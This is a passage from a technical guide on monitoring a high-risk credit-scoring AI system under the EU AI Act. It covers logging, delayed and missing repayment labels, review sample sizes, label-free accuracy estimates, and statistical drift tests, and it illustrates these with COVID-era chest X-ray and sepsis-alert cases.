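The logs under Article 12 need the right content, because a list of logins and error messages won't help anyone calculate accuracy. For each application, the bank should keep:

- The inputs as they stood when the system scored the application. If the log only links to the customer's file, someone may have updated the income by the time anyone checks it.
- The output, meaning the estimated probability of repayment as well as the decision, and the cut-off that applied that day.
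- The version of the model. Otherwise nobody can tell which version made which mistakes.
- Any override by a loan officer, with her reason.
- The later outcome, under the same reference number as the original application.

A short note in the log of the reason for each override would show differences between borrowers and other applicants that the model's data may miss, though banks may be tempted to leave it out. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment against them even though the scoring model would approve them. If the model's data do not include court judgments, nobody can reconstruct from those data this difference between the applicants who received loans and the rest.

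AESIA's guide to post-market monitoring (2025) lists 27 indicators that a provider could calculate from such records. AESIA defines an indicator as a measurement with an acceptable range and a known consequence if the value falls outside it. Eight of the indicators concern the AI system itself: the number of predictions, the time each one takes, the queue of waiting tasks, the error rate, accuracy, recall (the share of actual positive cases that the system finds), the F1 score (which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct), and changes in the statistics of the inputs. Another eight concern infrastructure, such as memory use and room temperature. Six concern users' actions, and five concern security.

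AESIA calls the lists a minimum, except for the security indicators, which it offers as examples. The lists omit the share of decisions that staff override and results by group, both of which the bank's overseer would need. A rise in overrides from 3% to 9% would be one of the earliest signs that the loan officers have noticed a problem. AESIA also marks the error rate, accuracy, recall and F1 with an asterisk and reserves them for periodic checks, because they often can't be calculated in real time. The remaining indicators could all look healthy while the system refused loans to the wrong people.

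### Late labels and missing labels

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. For the bank, it lasts 12 months. Outcomes arrive every day from the second year onwards, but they always concern decisions made a year earlier, so the bank never has outcomes for its most recent decisions.

The bank never receives many labels, because it cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which also occurs in criminal justice, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. A common response is to treat the approved applicants as representative of all applicants.

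Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the size of this problem because they had data that lenders rarely collect. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 39,579 small loans in Spain in the usual way, and 39% of them fell at least three months behind on payments. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of the randomly approved loans fell that far behind.

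The researchers then estimated a scoring model's quality from the approved loans alone and compared the estimate with the model's quality on the random sample. They measured quality by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The estimates from approved loans were too optimistic and typically off by 0.12, a large error on that scale.

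Kozodoi and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new loans. They add the refused applicants to the evaluation and give each one a random outcome, using the default probability from an earlier scoring model. They calculate the AUC, then repeat the process with new random outcomes until the average AUC stabilizes. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error to 0.01. In simulations, the method beat the usual approach even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the earlier model's probabilities. The method is inexpensive, and any bank with old scores could try it, but data from one micro-lender with very high default rates is limited evidence that it works. It also does not address the 12-month delay.

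AESIA shows how to explain an accuracy figure based on incomplete outcomes. For a system that recommends staff for promotion with "96% accuracy", AESIA suggests telling managers that the system was right about 96 of every 100 employees it recommended, and that this figure leaves out mistakes about employees it did not recommend. A bank should attach the same warning to any accuracy figure based on its own borrowers.

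Missing labels can also make the system worse over time. If the system refuses most thin-file applicants, the bank collects few outcomes for them, and the next version learns even less about them. AESIA describes the same loop in the promotion example, where retraining a system on its own past choices increases its confidence in them. AESIA also advises particular care when the metrics improve even though nobody has changed the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 requires the provider to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

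### What each remedy costs

The bank has several ways to judge the system's decisions, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | When results arrive | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for repayment | After 12 months | Only record-keeping | Covers last year's decisions, and only approvals |
| Expert review of a random sample | Within days for each file, but months for a small fall in accuracy | Experts' time | Experts cannot know who will repay |
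| Control group decided without the system | At once for decisions, after 12 months for repayment | Staff time, and perhaps worse decisions for some applicants | Compares the system with people, who also make mistakes |
| Random approval of some refused applicants | After 12 months | Bad loans, which also hurt the borrowers | Few cases from small groups |
| Estimate from the system's own probabilities | The same day | Very little | Fails if the link between inputs and repayment changes |

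If the bank approves half of its applicants, waiting for repayment will give it 500 outcomes a day from the second year on. But if the provider replaced the model in month six, many of the outcomes that arrive over the following year will result from the old version's decisions. In that case, the bank can run the new version on the logged inputs of past borrowers and check how it would have judged them. It can also compare early missed payments among this spring's borrowers with those among last spring's, each measured after three months. A missed payment isn't a default, but a clear rise would be worth investigating, and the bank would see it nine months before the final outcomes.

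For an expert review, the bank draws files at random, including refusals, and asks an experienced credit analyst to decide each one. She should record her decision before seeing the system's score, because otherwise she may just agree with it. She can find misread incomes and blank data fields within a week, but she cannot know whether the applicant will repay, so her decision is a substitute for the actual outcome. The bank therefore needs to measure how often experts agree with the system when it is new, and compare later agreement rates with that figure instead of the 92% in the instructions.

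AESIA recommends a control sample for the promotion system, where it is equally hard to tell whether a decision was right. The human resources team assesses some employees by hand under the old procedure, and the company then compares the system's decisions with the team's. This measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the team had always overlooked part-time staff, a system that also overlooked them would score very well.

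The bank can learn more than the company because its control group will produce outcomes. Suppose loan officers decide 20 randomly chosen applications a day without the system. If each file takes half an hour, this takes ten hours of work a day. After a year, the bank can check whether its officers do better than the system by comparing the share of bad loans among the approvals of each, provided that the two approved similar proportions of applicants. AESIA notes that a control sample can also provide retraining data that the system has not influenced.

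Random approvals, like Monedo's, are the only method in the table that directly shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. They are also the most expensive, and a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. A bank could limit the harm by offering only small loans, and only to applicants just below the cut-off, after checking that consumer credit law allows this. It would then learn a lot about borderline refusals but nothing about applicants further below the cut-off.

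### How many reviews it takes

An expert who reviews 20 files a week may find individual errors quickly, but she will need much longer to show that accuracy has fallen. Suppose it has dropped from 92% to 89%. The number of cases needed to detect this is

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the promised accuracy (0.92) and p₁ is the lower one (0.89). Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. Setting z_β to 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The test therefore needs about 560 cases, or 28 weeks of reviews.

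In 560 cases, the reviewer would expect about 45 errors at 92% accuracy and 62 at 89%. The bank would raise the alarm at around 56 errors. In those 28 weeks, the system would have scored 196,000 applications and made nearly 5,900 more wrong decisions than the bank expected from the instructions.

Larger falls can be detected much sooner. Detecting a fall from 92% to 82% takes about 60 cases, or three weeks of reviews. The bank can also detect small declines sooner by reviewing more files, since 20 reviews a day would reach 560 in four weeks. A provider that recommends a review sample in its instructions should state what size of fall the sample can detect and how long that takes. Otherwise, a reader may not realise that reviewing 20 files a week leaves small declines undetected for half a year.

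The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the system's. She would then agree with the system on 83.6% of files when its accuracy is 92%, and on 81.2% when it is 89%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4 and random variation increases, so the bank would need about 1,530 reviews, or 76 weeks, by which time the repayment outcomes would already have arrived.

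A fall in accuracy takes even longer to detect in a small group. Suppose that one applicant in 20 has a thin file, and that the provider found the system 90% accurate for this group. The bank would need about 670 thin-file cases to detect a fall to 87%, even with a perfect reviewer. A random sample of 20 files a week contains one such case on average, so collecting them would take almost 13 years, and by then the bank would probably have replaced the system several times.

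The bank can address this by deliberately drawing more files from thin-file applicants. If ten of the 20 weekly files came from this group, a fall in its accuracy from 90% to 87% would take 67 weeks to detect, and a fall to 80% would take seven. To calculate overall accuracy from such a sample, the bank has to weight the results by each group's real share, 5% for thin-file applicants and 95% for everyone else. It will also detect a general decline more slowly, because fewer files come from other applicants. No choice of sample removes this trade-off, and the provider should base its recommendation on which errors would do the most harm.

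Testing the results too often increases the risk of false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that someone who runs a test every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year. A bank that tests its accumulated reviews every Friday has the same problem, though less severely. It should either wait for all 560 cases before testing or use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the "anytime-valid" monitor that the paper proposes.

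Between formal tests, it helps to refer back to earlier results. In another AESIA example, the team responsible for the promotion system tests its accuracy repeatedly during the first month and gets 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%. Every result is above the 98% minimum, but the error rate has quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8%. Someone who compared each result only with the minimum would miss this increase, so AESIA recommends keeping a history of results.

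This is good advice, but the history should include the number of cases in each test. With 1,000 cases per test, the errors would rise from two to eight. If nothing had changed and the two tests produced ten errors between them, the later test would have eight or more of them about one time in 18, so the rise would be a good reason to test again but would not prove that performance had declined.

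### Estimating accuracy without labels

The cheapest method relies on the probabilities that the system already produces. Suppose it scores four applications and predicts for each whether the applicant will repay. Its probabilities that these four predictions are correct, often called its confidence, are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.95. The estimated accuracy is their average:

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.8125, or about 81%

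This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.80 turn out to be correct. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that modern neural networks are usually overconfident. The provider therefore has to adjust the probabilities using cases with known outcomes before anyone averages them.

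A credit system needs extra care because banks rarely set the cut-off at 50%. If a bank approves only applicants with at least an 85% probability of repayment, it refuses someone with a 70% probability, although she would probably repay. That refusal has only a 30% chance of being right, so the bank should use 30% when calculating the average. It should also calculate separate averages for approvals and refusals, because a combined average can hide poor accuracy on refusals. The estimate for refusals is less reliable because the bank has no repayment outcomes to show whether those probabilities are calibrated.

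Used properly, the method can detect some declines on the same day. Suppose that 80% of applicants are clear cases with a confidence of 0.95 and 20% are borderline cases with a confidence of 0.80. The estimated accuracy is 92%. If half of the applicants are borderline after an advertising campaign, the estimate drops to 87.5%. This estimate is right because the mix of applicants has changed but the link between their data and repayment has not. Such a change in the inputs is called data drift.

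Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the method cannot detect it. For example, 100 approved applicants might each have a 90% probability of repayment. If energy bills then double, perhaps only 80 of 100 people with the same incomes and credit histories will repay. Their application forms look the same as before, so the system still calculates 90% for each of them, and the estimate stays at 90% while the true figure is 80%. A more sophisticated formula would not help, because any estimate made only from inputs and outputs stays the same if the inputs and outputs do not change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, notes that after each recalibration, calibration is an assumption until someone checks it against new labels.

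### How the estimates have performed in tests

*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) reports that all the algorithms tested on factory data had well-calibrated confidence at first, but were badly calibrated once the data had drifted. For some of them, most clearly the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), confidence did fall along with accuracy, so it still had some value as a warning.

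Later work has concentrated on data drift, where there is more hope. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares the simple average with more complex estimators on synthetic data. The average often did better, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case. The paper also derives valid confidence intervals for the average, which a provider should display with any estimate. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, which offers monitoring software based on such methods.

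Some of the same researchers then developed a method called PAPE, presented in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025). It recalibrates the probabilities, giving extra weight to past cases that resemble the current ones, and then averages them as before. They tested it on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data, which are fairly similar to loan applications because they are tables of facts about people. According to Kivimäki's slides for the talk *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025), PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUC of all the methods tested. Kivimäki also notes that it is not guaranteed to work under concept drift, or when new cases are of a kind missing from the earlier data.

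Li and colleagues address uneven classes, where one outcome is much more common than another, as when 95 of every 100 of a bank's borrowers repay. Models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one, and applying the same adjustment to both can widen the gap. Li and colleagues adjust each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. In tests across 6,572 settings, their tool reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks. The tests used natural and medical images, with changes such as a different scanner, so a bank would have to repeat them on its own data.

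Another approach uses a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own biases distort the performance estimate once the data shift. The proposed method combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how closely the first model agrees with the combination. It consistently outperformed earlier methods across a range of datasets. For credit scoring, the benefit would depend on how much the second model differed from the first. Two models trained on the same old repayment records would probably miss the same change in borrowers' behaviour.

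Solozobov's tests come closest to the bank's situation, since they use about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud dataset and simulate blind periods of 30 to 180 days. He introduced different kinds of drift artificially and combined several indicators that need no labels. The indicators detected data drift, and mixtures of data and concept drift, in every test, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. He adds that confidence-based estimates usually overstate performance in that situation. The perfect detection rate for the other kinds of drift may not carry over to lending, because it comes from one independent researcher, one dataset and artificial drift. The failure to detect concept drift when inputs are unchanged also applies to lending, because indicators without labels can only use the inputs and the model's outputs, which stay the same.

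*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, whereas in practice changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together. For example, a bank might launch its advertising campaign in the same week that a supplier starts to deliver incomplete income data. Both may then affect the estimate, and only someone who checks the files can tell their effects apart.

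A provider that offers such an estimate should label it as an estimate on the screen and explain in the instructions that it assumes that the link between inputs and repayment has not changed. Before release, the provider can also test the estimate on a past year with known outcomes, preferably one with an economic downturn, and publish how far off it was. Once the bank has its own outcomes, it can check the predicted probabilities against them. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a control chart that adds up evidence that outcomes no longer match the predicted probabilities and signals when the total becomes too large. If the chart signals, the bank should stop relying on the estimate and increase its expert reviews until the provider has recalibrated the system.

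## Detecting drift in inputs and outputs

The bank in the credit example waits a year for its first repayment outcomes, but it has each day's applications and scores by that evening. If they differ from those of an earlier period, the bank can start to look for the cause. Because this comparison needs no labels, it is fast, but it cannot show by itself that the system has become less accurate.

### Data drift, label shift and concept drift

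Let x stand for what the bank knows about an applicant and y for whether she repays. Either can change, and so can the relationship between them.

| Change | What happens | Credit example | Do the inputs show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The mix of x changes, but people with the same x repay as often as before | A campaign at universities brings in more thin-file applicants | Yes |
| Label shift | The share of applicants who will repay changes, but the files of good and bad borrowers look as they did before | A rival bank tightens its rules, and more future defaulters apply here instead | Usually, because files typical of defaulters become more common |
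| Concept drift | People with the same x repay more or less often than before | Energy bills double | Only if the mix of x changes as well |

Label shift is the least intuitive of these. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same cough, so a doctor who sees a cough should be more ready to suspect flu. Similarly, if more of the bank's applicants are future defaulters, an applicant's true probability of repayment is lower than the system calculates, even though defaulters' files look the same as before.

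Like estimates of accuracy without labels, comparisons of inputs or outputs miss concept drift that leaves the applications unchanged. But inputs often change at the same time as their relation to the labels. A recession, for example, affects both who applies for credit and who repays it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) recommends assuming that a shift affects this relation unless there is reason to think otherwise. The bank should therefore treat an alarm about its inputs as a reason to suspect concept drift too, though it cannot rule out concept drift just because the inputs look normal.

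### What to compare with

The simplest check is a fixed range. In an invented example from AESIA, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640, and the monitoring system alerts the supervisors. A change that large is obvious without a statistical test. AESIA's example of a range for inputs is less useful because the range is so wide. The system receives texts with an average length of 6.8 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the acceptable average is 1 to 100, so the texts could become fourteen times as long without triggering an alert.

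More sensitive methods compare the current cases with a reference window, meaning a set of earlier cases that represents normal operation. The bank has several options, and the choice can matter more than the formula:

- The provider's test data. These show whether today's applicants resemble the people on whom the provider measured its 92% accuracy. If the bank's customers were different from the start, the alarm will sound on the first day and every day after that.
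- The bank's own first months with the system. This window suits the bank better, provided that an expert review found the system's decisions sound in those months.
- The previous month. A rolling window like this detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If applicants' average income fell by 1% a month, no monthly comparison would look alarming, yet after two years the average would be down by 21%.
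- The same month last year. People who borrow for Christmas may differ from people who borrow in March, and this window avoids a false alarm every December.

A fixed window for slow changes and a rolling one for sudden changes would be a reasonable minimum. The provider should specify both in the instructions for use, along with the number of cases each comparison needs.

### The population stability index

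Credit analysts mostly use the population stability index, or PSI, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes as the most widely used measure of its kind. The analyst divides the scores (or the values of one input) into bands and calculates the share of applicants in each band, both in the reference window (q) and now (P). The index is

PSI = Σ (P − q) · ln(P/q)

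where the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose the bank sets five score bands so that each held 20% of applicants in the reference window, and the shares have since moved towards the higher scores:

| Score band | Reference share (q) | Current share (P) | (P − q) · ln(P/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
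| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.135 therefore counts as a small change, although the lowest band's share has halved and the highest band's share has grown by half.

The critical review attributes these marks to Lewis, the author of a text on credit scoring, and calls them a rule of thumb. They take no account of the number of cases. The review also cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution, when nothing has changed. They recommend deriving the threshold from that distribution instead. With n current cases, m reference cases and five bands, pure chance pushes the PSI above

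9.49 × (1/n + 1/m)

only about 5% of the time.

For a day's 1,000 applications and a reference window of 30,000, this threshold is just under 0.01, about a tenth of the lower customary mark of 0.10. A PSI of 0.05 would then be strong evidence of a change, but a bank following the rule of thumb would ignore it. For small groups, the rule produces too many false alarms. About 50 thin-file applicants apply each day, and a month's reference window contains 1,500 of them, so the threshold for this group is 0.196. Even if nothing had changed, the group's PSI would exceed 0.10 on roughly three days in ten.

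A real change can still be too small to matter, so the bank needs one threshold to rule out chance and another for the size of change that justifies someone's time. The customary thresholds could serve as a starting point for the second, but the formula does not link 0.25 to a particular loss of accuracy.

The PSI has two other weaknesses. If a band is empty in one window and occupied in the other, the index becomes infinite, so the provider has to merge small bands. The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift. If the shares had moved towards the lower scores by the same amounts, the total would again have been 0.135. The loan officer needs to see the bands to know whether the applicants look better or worse than before.

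### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test calculates how unlikely the difference between two windows of data would be if both came from the same population. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the main options.

For a number such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of cases at or below each possible value in each window, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. In the PSI example, 60% of applicants were in the three lowest bands before and 45% are now, so the gap is at least 15 percentage points. At the 5% level, the test signals a change when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows. This threshold is 4.4 points when one day's applications are compared with a month's, so the test would easily detect the shift. With a month in each window, the threshold falls to 1.1 points,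 and the test will pick up differences too small for any loan officer to consider worth following up.

For categorical variables such as type of employment, the chi-squared test compares the count in each category with the count expected if the two windows had the same proportions.

Both tests treat one feature at a time and can miss a change in how features combine. For example, the share of applicants under 25 and the share with high incomes might both stay the same while far more of the young applicants report high incomes. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares all the features together. It measures how much more similar cases are to others in their own window than to cases in the other window. The software then shuffles the cases between the windows many times. If very few shuffles produce a discrepancy as large as the one between the real windows, the bank has evidence of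 a change.

Another option is to train a second model to classify applications as old or new. If it does better than chance on applications that were not in its training data, the two windows differ. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, this "domain classifier" did badly with 100 cases or fewer but caught up when it had more. It can also rank applications by how typical they look of the new period, so the overseer can open the top twenty and see what is different about them.

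### Forty features, forty chances of a false alarm

Suppose the scoring system uses 40 features, and the bank tests each one every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The bank would average two false alarms a day, or more than 700 a year, and its staff would stop reading them long before the year ended. In reality, features such as income and loan size are related, so false alarms tend to cluster. This lowers the chance of a false alarm on any given day, but the average remains two a day.

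The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 40 features is tested at 0.05/40 = 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. But the bank needs about twice as many cases to detect a real change in one feature with the same reliability. Rabanser and colleagues expected the correction to weaken detection more than it did. They found that separate tests with the correction performed about as well as tests that covered all features at once.

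A bank can also run fewer tests. The provider knows which features most influence the score, so it could choose eight to test daily and the rest to test monthly.

### Testing the model's outputs

The score already combines all 40 features and gives the most weight to those that matter for the decision, so it is a natural thing to test. Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, the outputs can even reveal how far the true outcomes have moved. Suppose that, in the provider's tests, the system rated as high-risk 70% of the people who defaulted and 10% of those who repaid. When 10% of applicants are future defaulters, it rates 16% of all applicants as high-risk (0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 10%). One month, that figure rises to 22%. If d is the new share of future defaulters, then

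0.70d + 0.10(1 − d) = 0.22

and d = 0.20. The bank can estimate that the share of future defaulters has doubled, many months before any of them defaults.

The method works even with a biased or inaccurate model, as long as the model's table of right and wrong answers (the confusion matrix) is invertible. Here, that means the 70% and the 10% must differ. Its weak point is that it assumes label shift. If a university campaign had brought in applicants with little credit history who repay well, the high-risk share might also have risen to 22%, and the estimate of 20% would be wrong. The two rates also come from people who received loans, so they may not hold for all applicants.

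Rabanser and colleagues tested whether outputs are useful for detecting other changes too. They altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class, and compared detection methods. Separate tests on the model's output probabilities worked best overall. They detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Tests on the raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. Large changes were detected more than half the time with 20 images, but small ones required 10,000 images to reach that rate. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the best method missed a third of cases even with 10,000 images.

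That last result matters for the bank because under-25s make up a tenth of its applicants. When their approval rate falls from 50% to 40%, the overall rate falls only from 50% to 49%. Detecting the overall fall takes about 15,500 applications, or more than two weeks, by the sample-size formula used earlier for expert reviews. Detecting the fall among under-25s takes about 150 of their applications, which arrive in two days. Testing the outputs separately for each important group is well worth the few extra tests.

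### Checking every day

All of these tests assume a fixed number of cases and a single test, so running them daily causes false alarms, just as testing the expert reviews every week does. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence case by case. For example, the bank might want to know whether the highest score band, which should contain 20% of applicants, now contains 30%. It starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 (0.30/0.20) for each application in the highest band and by 0.875 (0.70/0.80) for every other application. If the true share is still 20%, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank checks. If the share has been 30% from the beginning, the number typically reaches 20 after about a hundred applications, which the bank receives within a morning.

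However, the number shrinks towards zero while nothing is wrong, so after a change in month six it would first have to recover from six months of shrinkage. A common solution is to reset the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The bank then gives up the lifetime guarantee and accepts occasional false alarms, and the provider can calculate the average interval between them.

Early drift detectors also processed a stream of cases, but many tracked the model's errors and therefore needed labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) aims to detect drift quickly without labels, but it covers only label shift.

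### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a real change in data with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 findings. From March 2020, X-rays showing the cloudy patches typical of COVID-19 became common, and patients with other illnesses stayed away.

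The researchers compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two windows, and then moved both windows forward. They ran an MMD test on a compressed version of the images combined with the model's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The model's AUC barely changed, so monitoring performance alone would have missed both events.

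The changes were obvious to radiologists, so they did not need the test. Kore and colleagues analysed the data afterwards, so no alarm reached a hospital in March 2020. They also did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, which makes any single p-value below 5% less convincing.

In their other experiments, the researchers added extra patients of one type, and the test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. When they added men, the test never detected the change with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did once the extra men made up 40% of the sample. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, while the bank receives that many applications in four days. Sensitivity also varied by age group. The test detected the change with an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but only with an extra 30% of those over 65, and the researchers could not explain why. A provider should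 therefore test its detector on each group that matters before relying on it.

Kore and colleagues give a good reason to detect drift even when performance is stable. Performance figures often come from a small hand-labelled sample, which can become unrepresentative. The bank that draws extra files from thin-file applicants weights their results at 5%. If their share of applications rises to 15%, the bank's accuracy figure will be wrong until someone changes the weights.

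### Drift without harm

Many changes do no damage. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found a shift even between the official training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned at slightly different angles. This shift had no worrying effect on the model.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at J.P. Morgan created 7,273 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, one of them on credit. A test with access to the true errors found a rise in the average error in only 1,218 of the shifts, or about one in six. At that rate, a bank that retrained its model after every drift alarm would waste most of its effort.

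An earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), which Amoukou and colleagues describe, tests for harm directly. It calculates a lower limit for the average error since release and an upper limit for the error in the provider's tests. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a set tolerance. The limits remain valid however often someone checks, and the method makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it covers concept drift too. But it needs labels, so the bank would get its alarm a year late.

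Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. These predictions are usually poor, so the researchers use them only to separate likely large errors from the rest. They use old cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off for flagging cases, so that no more than about 20% of the flags are false. In operation, they track the share of new cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share rises too far.

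The method detected 83% of the harmful artificial shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. In the harder test, the researchers used US census data to train models to predict incomes in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came some 430 cases after the change. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not matter much.

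The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false flags do not become more common in operation. The method has no matching guarantee against misses, and it cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. It also averages over the whole period since release. After six months at an error rate of 8%, a month at 11% raises the average to only 8.4%, so a bank would have to restart the calculation regularly.

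*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that drift can be detected even when it does no harm. The researchers changed the internal values of two models that classify chest X-rays in a way that, mathematically, could not affect any output. A test on a compressed version of the internal values raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the test on internal values raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%.

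Shifts in the average output probabilities were also the best guide to how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) had worsened, but a measure based on the internal values was a better guide to losses in AUC. The provider therefore has to decide which kind of performance loss to detect before choosing a test. Both models fell slightly short of the study's quality threshold, but two better models of different designs showed the same separation. Badea and colleagues also tested a version of Amoukou and colleagues' method. It performed poorly, but they do not count this against the method because their version's error predictor was so weak. They mention WATCH, a newer sequential method, as a source of more informative alarms.

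Until such methods are more reliable, the best way to find out whether drift is harmful is to label a few cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the domain classifier to pick the cases most typical of the new period and checking the model on those. In their experiments, they needed labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the cases. At the bank, an experienced analyst could judge 30 such applications in two days. She would soon see, for example, whether the income column has switched from annual to monthly figures.

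In AESIA's promotion example, one of the system's inputs, the employees' ethnic group, differs significantly from its historical average after a few months. The monitoring system emails an alarm to the team responsible, which investigates and finds that the historical data make employees of a certain ethnicity or gender less likely to be promoted than equally qualified colleagues. The team reports the incident and releases an update to remove the bias.

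In this example, the alert led to the discovery of the bias partly by luck. A change in the mix of employees triggered it, but such a change is not evidence of unfair treatment. The bias came from old data, so it was probably present from the start. If the mix had stayed the same, there would have been no alert, and the system would have kept passing over the same people. Comparing promotion rates among similarly qualified employees would have tested for the bias directly.

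### The sepsis alerts that nurses noticed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts. Nurses had reported getting too many. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

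*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the model generated alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after that first case, the daily number of patients had fallen by about a third, to 6,634, but the number with alerts had risen by 43%, to 1,363, or 21% of patients.

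A simple chart of the outputs could have shown the change earlier if it had tracked the share of patients with an alert rather than the number of alerts. One week after the first case, there were 911 alerts a day, which was normal. But the hospitals were emptying, and the share of patients with an alert had already risen to 11%. It reached 15% a week later.

These figures do not show whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been right. Either way, the nurses had good reason to complain, since staff in a crisis could not respond to every alert, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than a new virus.

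Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas the second, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but results varied widely between institutions and staff still faced a high burden of alerts. Because the model differs between hospitals, the supplier cannot provide a single reference window for all customers. Each hospital has to record its own baseline, preferably before the next epidemic.

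## Flagging individual cases the system was not built for

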